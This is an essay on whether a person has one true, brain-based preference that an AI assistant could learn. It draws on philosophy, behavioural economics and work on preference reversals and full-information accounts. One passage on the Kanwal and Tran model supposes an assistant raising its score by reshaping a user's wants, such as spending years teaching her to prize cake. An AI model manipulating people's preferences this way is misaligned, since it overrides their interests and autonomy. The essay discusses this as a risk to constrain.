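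The assistant could try to translate what Ana wants into its own terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a method for an agent that replaces its model of the world. Suppose U assigns a number to each state in the old model. The agent constructs a function φ that matches each state s of the new model to states of the old one, choosing φ so that the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. It then values s at U(φ(s)).

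For Ana, this method might match toxins to lack of sleep, which predicts her headaches. But she may also have worried about toxins because she thought they would make her ill in twenty years, in which case eating less cake might be the better translation. How accurate the predictions are doesn't show which of these mattered to her.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when translation is certain to be possible. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each variable has to account for everything that links the observations, so that once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. One agent can be sure that her variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, exactly when either observation alone is also enough to work out the value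 of hers.

One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two widely separated portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to work out the temperature, and anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one portion by examining the other. The requirement that each observation be sufficient follows from allowing the other agent to use any variable that accounts for the link between the portions. That agent could use X₁ itself or X₂ itself, so the temperature has to be a function of each.

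Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that tolerates small errors, so many everyday concepts might approximately qualify. This would help explain why people can translate between languages. But such variables don't always exist, and the result doesn't apply to Ana's toxins. It covers only observations about which both agents make the same predictions, and Ana and her assistant disagree about how she will feel after a juice fast.

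A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that designers shouldn't impose a translation, because people have often discovered that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have views about how to deal with that. The assistant would instead learn how Ana thinks she should revise her wants when her beliefs turn out to be false. This seems better than matching predictions, but Ana may have no view until somebody tells her about the toxins, and her view may depend on how they tell her.

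The dependence claim could still be true despite all of this. Two people with identical brains have identical models, so they rank outcomes identically when the outcomes are described in the terms of those models. A scientist might discover from Ana's brain that Ana prefers fewer toxins to more, but the scientist wouldn't know from this which of the assistant's plans would give Ana what she wants.

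### Preferences on paper

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers proposed that the mind can extend beyond the brain in a more literal sense. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes anything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so what is written there can count as one of his beliefs.

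Suppose Otto also keeps a list of priorities that puts family above friends and a quiet evening above a party. When two invitations arrive for the same day, he reads the list and accepts whichever ranks higher. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for the notebook, and the list meets them. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at it easily, accepts what he reads without question, and wrote the priorities down because he endorsed them.

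Now imagine a second Otto who has an identical brain but whose notebook lists the same items in the opposite order. If the lists are part of their preferences, the two men have different preferences even while both notebooks are closed, and the dependence claim is false.

Functionalists define a mental state, such as a preference, by the role it plays. As *patrolling the minds boundaries* (2020) points out, they have always had to allow that states outside the body could play the role of beliefs and desires. Dietrich and List defend mentalism partly by appeal to such roles, so they would need a further reason to insist that preferences are in the head.

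Fred Adams, Ken Aizawa and Robert Rupert object that causing something is different from constituting it. A map influences where a driver goes without being part of her mind. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink use the term "embedded cognition" for the rival view that outside resources affect mental processes that take place entirely inside the body. On that view, the two Ottos would start with the same preference, perhaps for doing whatever the list recommends. Their preferences would differ only once reading the lists had changed their brains in different ways.

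The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Clark and Chalmers took this distinction into account. They counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind because of the role it plays, and a map in a car doesn't usually play that role. Critics reply that ink on paper means something only because somebody interprets it, whereas thoughts need no interpreter. Another doubt is whether information must be accepted automatically to count as part of a person's mind. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes a man, Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. If automatic acceptance were necessary, those names would not be part of his mind, even though they come from his own brain.

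People who accept that tools can extend someone's thinking may still doubt that preferences can lie outside the brain. Gertler finds it more contentious to claim that particular beliefs can lie outside someone's brain than to claim that a calculator they always carry can be part of their cognitive processing. Similarly, Otto's list could be part of how he makes decisions without being one of his preferences.

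Whether Otto's list is only a record of his preferences or part of them matters in practice when someone tampers with it. Clowes and colleagues imagine that Otto has moved his notebook to an online account. Suppose an events company breaks into the account overnight and moves parties to the top of his list. If the list is only a record, Otto still prefers quiet evenings and now has false information about his priorities, so an assistant should restore the old order. If the list is part of his preference, the company has changed what he wants, and an assistant that served only his present preferences would have no reason to change it back.

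Clark and Chalmers could answer that Otto never endorsed the new order, so it fails their last condition. But a functionalist can't easily use this answer, because the altered list guides Otto just as the old one did, and where a state came from isn't part of what it does now. So if Otto still wants quiet evenings, the list is better treated as a record of his preferences than as part of them. This is some evidence for the objection that causing isn't constituting, though it comes from one imaginary case. Someone who rejects the objection can still hold that Otto's preferences depend on his brain and his notebook together.

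### Interests of the body

Ana's body is also outside her brain. Without her noticing, it keeps her blood sugar, temperature and fluid balance within narrow limits, and her immune system destroys some cells that could become cancers. An observer could infer targets for Ana's body from how it responds, just as they can infer a thermostat's target from when the heating comes on. If these targets count as preferences, a system that learned only from what people say and choose would miss most of them.

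A girl with anorexia may sincerely say that she doesn't want to eat while her heart rate and blood pressure fall dangerously low. An assistant that considered only her stated preference would help her starve. It should know about the danger, but whether her body has a preference depends on whether "preference" means what is better *for* her or what is better *according to* her. Food is better for her whatever her brain represents, so her preferences in the first sense depend on her whole body. Two people with identical brains could also have different preferences in this sense if one had a kidney disease she didn't know about that made salty food dangerous for her.

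When people ask what someone prefers, they usually mean how she herself ranks the options, and a kidney disease she doesn't know about doesn't change how she ranks dinners. It is also hard to count every bodily process as expressing a preference. If a dying patient in severe pain has refused further treatment in writing, her heart still beats and her wounds still heal, but few people would take that as evidence that part of her disagrees with the refusal.

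Most bodily needs matter to people because they want to be healthy. Ana's brain can contain the desire for health while her body determines what would satisfy it, much as doctors' use of "arthritis" determines where Larry's money should go. The argument is therefore a good reason for an assistant to learn medicine. It is a problem for the dependence claim only if what is good for a person counts as her preference even when nothing in her brain ranks it above the alternatives.

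### How surroundings form preferences

*Adaptive preferences* are preferences that people form because the alternatives are out of reach. The philosopher Jon Elster introduced them in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A clearer case is a woman who grows up where girls can't go to university and comes to prefer not to study, since the fox may have changed only his belief about how the grapes taste. Elster distinguished this largely unconscious process from a deliberate effort to want what one can have.

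Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who measures well-being by how far people's preferences are satisfied. By that measure, the university can exclude the woman without making her worse off. Gabriel objects that satisfying such preferences entrenches deprivation. The objection applies here because an assistant that learned what she wanted would have no reason to mention the university.

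Other people may shape preferences much more deeply than this. On one hypothesis, the brain's built-in rewards mainly concern basic needs such as food, water and shelter, and most of what a well-fed person does with her day depends on language and culture instead. A child learns what "honest" and "lazy" mean from how people use them, and the praise and blame that go with the words make honesty attractive and laziness unpleasant. Later she can ask herself what an honest person would do, and act on the answer even when there is no obvious reward. Ana's morning resolution might come more from her idea of a disciplined person than from any bodily drive.

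This would explain why some societies have cared so much about honour or piety and others so little. But the hypothesis is speculative, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research suggesting that cultures don't invent values freely. People in many different societies organise their values around the same few dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. That could reflect a shared human nature, or problems that every society has to solve.

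However strong these influences are, they are compatible with the dependence claim, that a person's preference is a function of her present brain. The music on a vinyl record depends on who was in the studio, but two records with identical grooves play the same music. Similarly, a person's history can affect her preference, but only by affecting her present brain.

Suppose a second woman was free to go to university, tried it and disliked it, and by coincidence her brain is now identical to that of the woman who never had the chance. They must have the same memories, so at least one of them misremembers her youth. They can also have the same preference not to study. Content externalists may still say that the two women's thoughts are about different things, but that argument is separate from the one about adaptation.

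Their histories might change how much weight each preference deserves. Many people would offer the first woman a place at university anyway, and would take the second at her word. If a woman's true preference is defined as one she didn't form through lack of opportunity, the two women's true preferences differ and the dependence claim is false of them. That definition is another normative assumption, which a scan could not justify.

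### When the system is part of the surroundings

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems now help form the preferences they are supposed to learn. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Recommender systems have also made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. These studies are about moods, politics and consumption, so they are only indirect evidence about what people want. They also concern platforms that select content, and an assistant that talks to someone every day could have a larger or different effect.

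To represent this influence, Kanwal and Tran treat preferences as part of the situation that the system can change. At each time t, there is a state of the world x, a state of the person's preferences θ and a state of her beliefs b. The next states follow from

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ),

where a is what the system does and m is how its designers have set up the interaction, including how it presents options and asks questions. In the usual approach, the preferences stay fixed while the system tries to satisfy them. Here, an assistant could get Ana a higher score either by bringing her what she wants or by getting her to want what it brings. Each θ can still be a state of Ana's brain, so the model doesn't conflict with the dependence claim.

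It leaves open which θ the assistant should serve. Kanwal and Tran discuss a cautious rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may follow a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference under consideration. Ana's morning preferences rule out bringing her cake and her evening preferences rule out hiding it, so the assistant would leave the cake where it was. Kanwal and Tran expect that in practice the rule would often lead to inaction.

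Kanwal and Tran propose instead that the system improve people's lives within several limits. One is that a person should endorse what happened to her, judging by the preferences she has at the end. An assistant could meet this limit alone by spending ten years teaching Ana to care about cake above all else, because she would then approve of the result. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs. Somebody has to decide how large a shift is too large, and Ana's answer may change over the ten years.

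## Whether a person has exactly one preference

Ana could have more than one ranking at the same time, wherever her rankings are located. The uniqueness claim is that exactly one of them is her true preference. One way to test this is to ask a person for the same ranking by two different methods. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, compares this to weighing. A pan balance and a sliding scale show the same object to be the heavier of two, and two methods of measuring preference should also give the same ranking if the person has only one preference.

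### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with the same or nearly the same expected value, which is the average amount a bet would pay over many plays. One bet in each pair was fairly safe and the other was a long shot. The table shows two of these pairs and one that the researchers later used in a Las Vegas casino.

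| Pair | Safe bet | Long shot | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pair | 99% chance to win $4, 1% to lose $1 | 33% chance to win $16, 67% to lose $2 | $3.95 and $3.94 |
| Students, sixth pair | 80% chance to win $4, 20% to lose $0.50 | 10% chance to win $40, 90% to lose $1 | $3.10 and $3.10 |
| Casino | 11/12 chance to win $3, 1/12 to lose $6 | 2/12 chance to win $19.75, 10/12 to lose $1.25 | $2.25 and $2.25 |

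In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of six pairs. About an hour later, they imagined that they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83 per cent of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. 127 students (73 per cent) did this every time they had chosen the safe bet. When students had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only about 6 per cent of the time.

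Psychologists call this pattern *preference reversal*. It doesn't seem to come from indifference, since the students rated the strength of their preferences at nearly 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and just as high when they reversed. The bets in this experiment were imaginary, but the result was similar when 14 other students played for real money on a roulette wheel. Six of them reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino patrons in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973). Of those who chose the safe bet in the table, 87 per cent put a higher price on the long shot.

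In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) set out to show that their field could ignore these results. They listed 13 possible flaws in the experiments, including that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running them. They removed as many of these flaws as they could and still found reversals. Among people who chose the safe bet, the reversal rate was 56 per cent without real stakes and 70 per cent with them.

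Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use different procedures for pricing bets and choosing between them. Someone pricing a long shot starts from the $16 prize and reduces it to allow for the odds, but doesn't reduce it enough. Someone choosing has no such starting point and gives more weight to the chance of winning. In the first experiment, the students' prices for long shots were on average $3.56 above the expected value, while their prices for safe bets were 7 cents below it. Slovic describes a later experiment that supports this explanation. When the prizes were harder to convert into a price, such as a week of free cinema or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

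### Constructed or badly measured

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences when asked, rather than reading them off a complete list in their heads. People's answers also depend on how they are asked when no gambling is involved. In one study, 67 per cent of people choosing between two road-safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive. From their figures, the researchers inferred that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. In another study, 41 per cent of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

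The rival explanation is that each person has one stable preference and the experiments measure it badly. The simplest version is that people make random errors when they answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this version by assuming that people truly prefer the safe bet in a share p of cases, and that errors sometimes reverse their answers in either task. The results of the first experiment would then require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, which is impossible because it can never exceed 0.25.

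Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, defend a better version. People often give different answers when they face the same choice again, so they model a preference as a set of probabilities. Suppose a man is equally likely to choose a safe bet or a long shot, and finds each as attractive as the same sum of money. If he is offered a larger sum, he might take it over the safe bet 93 per cent of the time but over the long shot only 73 per cent, because his choices about the long shot vary more. The probability that he picks the safe bet over the long shot, the long shot over the money and the money over the safe bet is then 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93, or about 13 per cent. The probability that he makes the opposite three choices is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 3 per cent. An experimenter could easily mistake this difference for a circular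 preference.

Loomes and Pogrebna also inferred how much each bet was worth to a person from repeated choices between the bet and sums of money. Reversals largely disappeared. But when they asked the same people to state the values directly, the usual pattern came back strongly. Collins and James (2015) likewise attribute reversals to a combination of random variation and how the experimenter asks the question.

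This is good evidence that people's choices between simple bets come from something like a single ranking, with some noise, and that stated prices distort it. But it doesn't show that choices are the correct measure. Slovic points out that calling a price too high only describes how it differs from a choice, and choices have biases of their own. In the road-safety study, people may have picked the programme that saved more lives because that was easier to justify, and the other group may have thought harder about the cost. Most people also know how to compare sums of money, so their choices between bets may be unusually orderly.

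Economists eventually got rid of reversals in experimental markets, where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. Here too, the participants may have learned to report a preference they already had, or they may have settled on a consistent one because inconsistency was expensive.

Dan Simon (2008) found that people's preferences changed while they were making a decision, then returned to their earlier level after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. He takes this to mean that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But his participants must have had fairly stable preferences to return to, so his results also give some support to the view that preferences exist before the decision.

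### Changing a preference without a reward

Other changes last much longer. *A Neural Pathway for Nonreinforced Preference Change* (Schonberg and Katz, 2020) reviews experiments that changed people's preferences without rewarding them. In one method, participants see snacks on a screen one at a time and press a button as fast as they can whenever a neutral sound follows a snack. Later they tend to choose the snacks that the sound followed over others, and the effect can last for months.

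People also come to like unfamiliar faces and Chinese-style characters more after seeing them more often. Choosing an item can make a person like it more afterwards, in one case for years. Controlling where people look changes their preferences within seconds. Looking longer at something makes them like it more if it is attractive and less if it is unpleasant, which suggests that attention amplifies an existing preference.

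Schonberg and Katz are cautious about what causes these effects. Participants might find pressing the button in time rewarding, even though nobody pays them for it. As far as Schonberg and Katz know, nobody has tested whether the effects of gaze last beyond the trial.

These experiments are weaker evidence than they may seem against the view that a person has exactly one preference. If a sound makes Ana prefer almonds to raisins, she may have had just one preference before the training and just one afterwards. But the sound had nothing to do with how almonds taste, so if Ana learned why she now prefers them, she might not regard the new preference as any more truly hers than the old one. Preference reversals challenge the view more directly, because the two answers come only an hour apart and nothing happens in between to change the person's mind.

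### Two careers and a small raise

A person might also have no preference between two options, even if nobody interferes with her and she makes no errors. Suppose Ana is choosing between teaching and carpentry. She knows both jobs well and prefers neither. Then the carpentry firm offers her an extra €500 a year. She prefers carpentry with the raise to carpentry without it, but she still doesn't prefer carpentry to teaching.

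If Ana had ranked the two careers equally, the raise would have made her prefer carpentry. Anything better than carpentry would also be better than teaching, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. The raise didn't make her prefer carpentry, so she didn't rank the two equally. She doesn't prefer either one, so her ranking is *incomplete*. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

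No single utility function can represent her preferences, because she prefers neither job to the other and doesn't prefer carpentry with the raise to teaching. A function that gives teaching a higher number than carpentry implies that she prefers teaching, and one that gives it a lower number implies that she prefers carpentry. A function that gives them equal numbers implies that she prefers carpentry with the raise to teaching.

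A set of utility functions can represent Ana's preferences. She prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first option a higher number.

| Option | Function that stresses working with people | Function that stresses making things |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 10 | 6 |
| Carpentry | 6 | 10 |
| Carpentry with the raise | 7 | 11 |

Both functions rank carpentry with the raise above carpentry without it, so Ana prefers it. They rank teaching and carpentry in opposite orders, with or without the raise, so she has no preference between teaching and either version of carpentry. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions can represent any preferences over gambles that meet the usual conditions of expected utility theory, except possibly completeness.

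One objection to the argument is that being equally good doesn't always carry over from one comparison to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Someone who likes unsweetened coffee can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and may rank the two cups in each pair equally, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The example depends on differences too small to notice. Ana does notice €500, so her case needs another explanation.

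She might also have a complete ranking that she hasn't discovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's ranking. She can fill the first kind in only one way, by finding out more or thinking harder. She could fill the second kind in several ways, and she can't fill the third kind at all. Its example of the third kind is a person who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Such options are often *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit measures them both.

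These possibilities are hard to tell apart by experiment. If Ana had a noisy ranking with a tie between the careers, she would choose each about half the time, and the raise would make her choose carpentry only slightly more often. Someone with an incomplete ranking who picked arbitrarily might make almost the same choices.

A ranking with gaps could still be the only one that is truly Ana's, so incompleteness alone doesn't refute the uniqueness claim. But a system that needs a number for every option has to fill the gaps, and if they can be filled in several ways, the result depends partly on the designers' choices. If the gaps are left open, Ana could swap carpentry with the raise for teaching, and then teaching for carpentry without the raise, since she has nothing against either swap. She would end up €500 a year worse off. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up, but then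 her choices would depend partly on her history and not just on her ranking.

### Morning Ana and evening Ana

Ana can easily compare cake with no cake, but she prefers to go without in the morning and to eat the cake in the evening. Even if she has exactly one preference at each moment, an assistant that does her weekly shopping has to serve her both when she writes the list and when she opens the cupboard.

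Ana's doctor could argue that her real preference is the one she has when neither outcome is close enough to tempt her, because she sees things more clearly from a distance. The earlier calculation divides each value by 1 plus the delay in half-days. In the morning, the cake counts for 5 and feeling well the next day for about 5.3, which is almost a tie. A week before that morning, the cake counts for 10/16, or about 0.63, and feeling well for 16/17, or about 0.94. As the distance grows, the ratio of feeling well to cake approaches 16 to 10, because the half-day between the two outcomes matters less.

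The baker could reply that distance from the craving distorts Ana's judgment too. In the morning she doesn't feel the craving, so it's easy to promise to resist it. In the evening she has to resist it, and she knows better how much she wants the cake. Counting the mornings on which Ana regrets the cake wouldn't settle this either, because the count depends on when and how often somebody asks her.

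The economist Thomas Schelling described a more serious case in *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984). A pregnant woman asks her obstetrician not to give her anaesthesia during the birth, even if she begs for it, and then begs for it during labour. In a study published the same year, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked women about anaesthesia before, during and after labour. Before labour, they tended to prefer to avoid it. During active labour they tended to want pain relief, but a month later they tended once more to prefer avoiding anaesthesia.

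The woman's earlier and later answers agree, which is a reason to give them some weight. But she gave them when she wasn't in pain, and few doctors would refuse relief to a patient in agony because of what she had said a month before. Most people would be more willing to help Ana keep her resolution, perhaps because missing a slice of cake hurts less and because she asks for help so often. These are reasons for how to treat someone whose preferences conflict, but they don't show that one of the preferences was unreal.

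A person can also have conflicting preferences at the same time. While eating cake, Ana may wish she didn't want it. Many philosophers would give priority to the wish because it is about what kind of person to be, and some would ask what Ana would want after ideal reflection. Either rule needs a defence, since the craving is as much a part of her as the wish.

### Removing the errors

Many behavioural economists think that people have coherent preferences underneath their inconsistent choices. They try to identify the errors, remove them and recover what is left. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge* (2008), judge people's decisions against what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its account of Thaler's prize-winning work in economics, notes that he speaks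 of three limits on people: bounded rationality, bounded willpower and bounded self-interest. Bounded self-interest includes caring for other people, which is not a mistake, so an economist would have to decide which of these limits are errors before correcting anything.

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a precise method for correcting stated preferences in 2001. Suppose a patient says she is indifferent between living with a chronic illness and having an operation with a 90 per cent chance of curing her and a 10 per cent chance of killing her. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, expected utility theory gives life with the illness a value of 0.9. But experiments suggest that people typically treat a 90 per cent chance as if it were about 71 per cent. Correcting for this alone lowers that value to about 0.71. A doctor who relied on the corrected value would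 recommend an operation with an 80 per cent chance of success, which the patient would refuse.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this approach for treating a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before they become choices. Psychologists explain choices by attention, memory and association, and these processes produce sensible choices as well as foolish ones. Infante and his co-authors see no evidence in psychology for a separate agent whose preferences would remain without these processes.

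They support this with a cafeteria customer who takes whichever food is at the front of the counter, sometimes fruit and sometimes cake. They then imagine that he can reason perfectly, knows every fact about both foods, and knows that the display affects what he feels like eating. But his original choices involved no false belief or mistake in logic, so he couldn't work out which food he really prefers by reasoning better. Self-control wouldn't help either, because he would first have to know which of the two desires to control.

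Thaler's own best-known discovery, the *endowment effect*, raises the same difficulty. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits him with naming this tendency of people to value things more just because they own them. If a woman would pay at most €3 for a mug but, once she owned it, wouldn't sell it for less than €6, an economist who wants one value for the mug has to decide whether buying or owning distorts her judgement.

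The approach works much better for mistaken beliefs. In a lecture published by Chicago Booth, Thaler describes the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples. A man who refuses to swim because he has just read about a shark attack may overestimate the danger, and telling him the true risk does not change his wish to stay alive. The man who drank petrol from a gin bottle made an equally clear mistake.

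Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students whose choices and prices conflicted, which provides a small test of whether people treat their own inconsistencies as errors. One student chose a safe bet over a long shot three times, but settled on prices of 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. The experimenters could sell him the long shot for 550, let him exchange it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet, and they could do it again. Six of the 11 students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more changed one after hearing how this scheme worked. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. The experimenters pushed harder the longer a student resisted, so some of the nine who changed an answer may have given in without discovering a mistake.

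The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Infante and his co-authors that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner agent. He treats preferences as evidence about what is good for a person, and argues that removing the effects of ignorance or confusion improves that evidence. This is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it means giving up the idea that the person had the corrected ranking all along.

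Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already proposed a more modest rule in 2009. Roughly, an economist counts X as better than Y for someone only if she never picks Y when X is available, whatever the circumstances. The rule leaves some options unranked, but it doesn't require finding a hidden preference. The economist may exclude choices made while misinformed or confused, although deciding which to exclude again requires a standard for errors. If Ana's morning and evening choices both count, an assistant following the rule could conclude that she prefers fresh cake to stale cake, but it couldn't determine whether to bring her any.

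## Building one preference out of a person's conflicting attitudes

Someone who doubts that Ana has a consistent ranking hidden behind her inconsistent choices can still try to construct one, by applying a procedure to her conflicting attitudes and defining her true preference as the result. Many philosophers have favoured procedures in which Ana learns everything relevant and then decides what she wants. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour doesn't determine a person's preferences, has instead proposed collecting the attitudes she has now and adding them up.

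### What Ana would want if she knew everything

*Full-information accounts* define what is good for a person as what she would want if she knew what each option would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, introduces them with the example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. These are accounts of well-being, but they also define an idealised preference. Sobel traces them to John Stuart Mill and counts Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls among their defenders.

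Richard Brandt's 1979 version picks out the desires that would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly confronted the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed imagining a second Ana, Ana+, who knows everything about herself and her circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. On his account, what is good for Ana is what Ana+ would want Ana to want. Railton can't simply use what Ana+ wants for herself, because the two women are in different positions. Ana+ has no use for a book on nutrition, since she knows what is in it, but she may well want Ana to read it.

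David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should care about better-informed desires. He pointed out that repairing a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the position of the hands *made* it three o'clock, a repair couldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, improving Ana's desires seems to make sense only if some things are good for her regardless of what she desires, and improved desires would track those things better.

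Sobel replies that the point of informing people is to make sure their desires are about the real options. To test carefully which ice cream someone likes best, we would clean her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry for each one and vary the order of tasting. These precautions ensure that she is responding to the ice cream rather than to something else, such as the taste of toothpaste. They don't assume that one flavour is best for her regardless of what she likes.

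This is a good answer for people who are wrong about their options, but Ana has eaten hundreds of slices of cake and knows how she feels the next morning. Even with more information, she might keep making resolutions and breaking them. Railton also excludes errors of reasoning, but someone has to decide whether caring more about the near future is an error.

### Lives that nobody could compare

Sobel defends informing people's desires, but he argued earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that full information is unworkable as a standard. Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. Some facts about a life may be impossible to learn without living it, so Ana+ would have to live as a teacher and as a carpenter before comparing the two. If she lives one life after the other, she takes up carpentry with a teacher's memories and never learns what it is like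 for a carpenter without them. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge the lives differently at different times.

Gwern thinks the argument depends on assuming that Ana+ must never be wrong, a standard that no way of making moral judgements could meet. Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 thesis Gwern discusses, would let the informed self compare lives in pairs and accept a rough result, as people do with ice cream. A reader of Gwern's post suggested that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable.

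Rosati (1995) makes a stronger argument in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, Rosati considers someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity. Choosing a flavour of ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but each of these lives would make the chooser a different sort of person, and only that sort of person could appreciate it. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to change so completely that she would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

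Norlin doesn't think Rosati has proved that such an adviser is impossible. He also suggests that an account could require only knowledge that a person is *capable* of having. Murphy (1999) likewise thinks a more modest requirement might avoid these objections.

Neither argument refutes the claim that Ana has exactly one true preference. If sampling lives is merely beyond human abilities, the procedure is hard to run but may still have one correct result. If no possible adviser could compare certain lives, Ana's ranking has gaps, as it did with the two careers, but it may still be her only true ranking. The modest version is easier to run, but if Ana can learn only some of the facts, the result may depend on which ones she learns.

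### When the order of learning matters

The order in which Ana learns these things may affect what she ends up wanting, even if she learns them all. Suppose cake is worth 10 to her and feeling well is worth 8. A medical lecture would halve the value of cake to her, and reading her grandmother's recipe book would add 4 to it. If she hears the lecture first, the value of cake ends up at 10/2 + 4 = 9, and she prefers cake. If she reads the recipes first, its value is (10 + 4)/2 = 7, and she prefers to go without.

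An ideal reasoner's *beliefs* wouldn't depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by some factor, and the product is the same in any order. But wants don't have to follow the rules of evidence. A vivid film about digestion could put Ana off cake for life without telling her anything she would consider a reason to avoid it. Loeb (1995) recommends abandoning full-information accounts partly because they are based on what information would cause a person to want, rather than what it would give her reason to want.

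This problem does threaten the idea that a person has one true preference. In the ice cream test, varying the order helps because the taste of the previous flavour fades, and the favourite is whichever flavour wins regardless of order. With the lecture and the recipe book, Ana's ranking depends on which comes first, and neither order seems more correct. A designer could keep only the comparisons on which all orders agree, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does with choices. That would restore a single ranking, with cake and no cake left unranked against each other, but only because the designer had decided to require agreement and chosen which orders to consider.

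### Advice from a stranger

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser would have any authority over the person she advises. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to feel for the friends to understand how much this hurts them, and so may want her to stop. But if the woman herself has no empathy, her adviser's wish may not move her, just as a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her loves it.

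Murphy quotes Sobel's related worry that a full-information account removes limitations that help shape how people value things. A woman who could remember every day of her life perfectly might see no point in keeping photographs, but her advice to throw them out would be useless to someone who forgets.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that a person's motives include her ideals. If the blunt woman already wishes she were kinder, the adviser's advice reflects one of her own motives. This reply works for Ana, who wishes she didn't crave cake, but not for a blunt woman who has no wish to be kinder.

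An adviser who is a stranger to Ana could still have one complete, stable ranking. The procedure would then produce a unique result, but that result might not be Ana's preference.

### Armstrong's procedure

Armstrong tries to leave Ana as she is and looks for her preferences in the small mental models people use when they think about what to do. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone going to the cinema who would like a friend to come. Her model contains the film, herself and the friend's presence or absence, and hardly anything else would change her preference. Armstrong calls this a *partial preference*. It compares situations that differ in only one respect, and its weight is how strongly she holds it.

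People may lie about what they want or fail to act on it, but Armstrong thinks they usually know when their words differ from their thoughts. He therefore defines preferences by people's internal models, which he acknowledges is a normative assumption. The theorem he proved with Mindermann does not apply to this definition because it covers only behaviour.

At any moment Ana is using only a few such models. Armstrong would fill in the rest with what she would think if someone asked her a short question. The question has to be short because a long description could create the preference the questioner is looking for. He would give less weight to answers about very strange situations. When a preference rests on a false belief, he would count the preferences behind it instead. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, Armstrong would count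 his wishes to be happy and respected but not the wish for the date.

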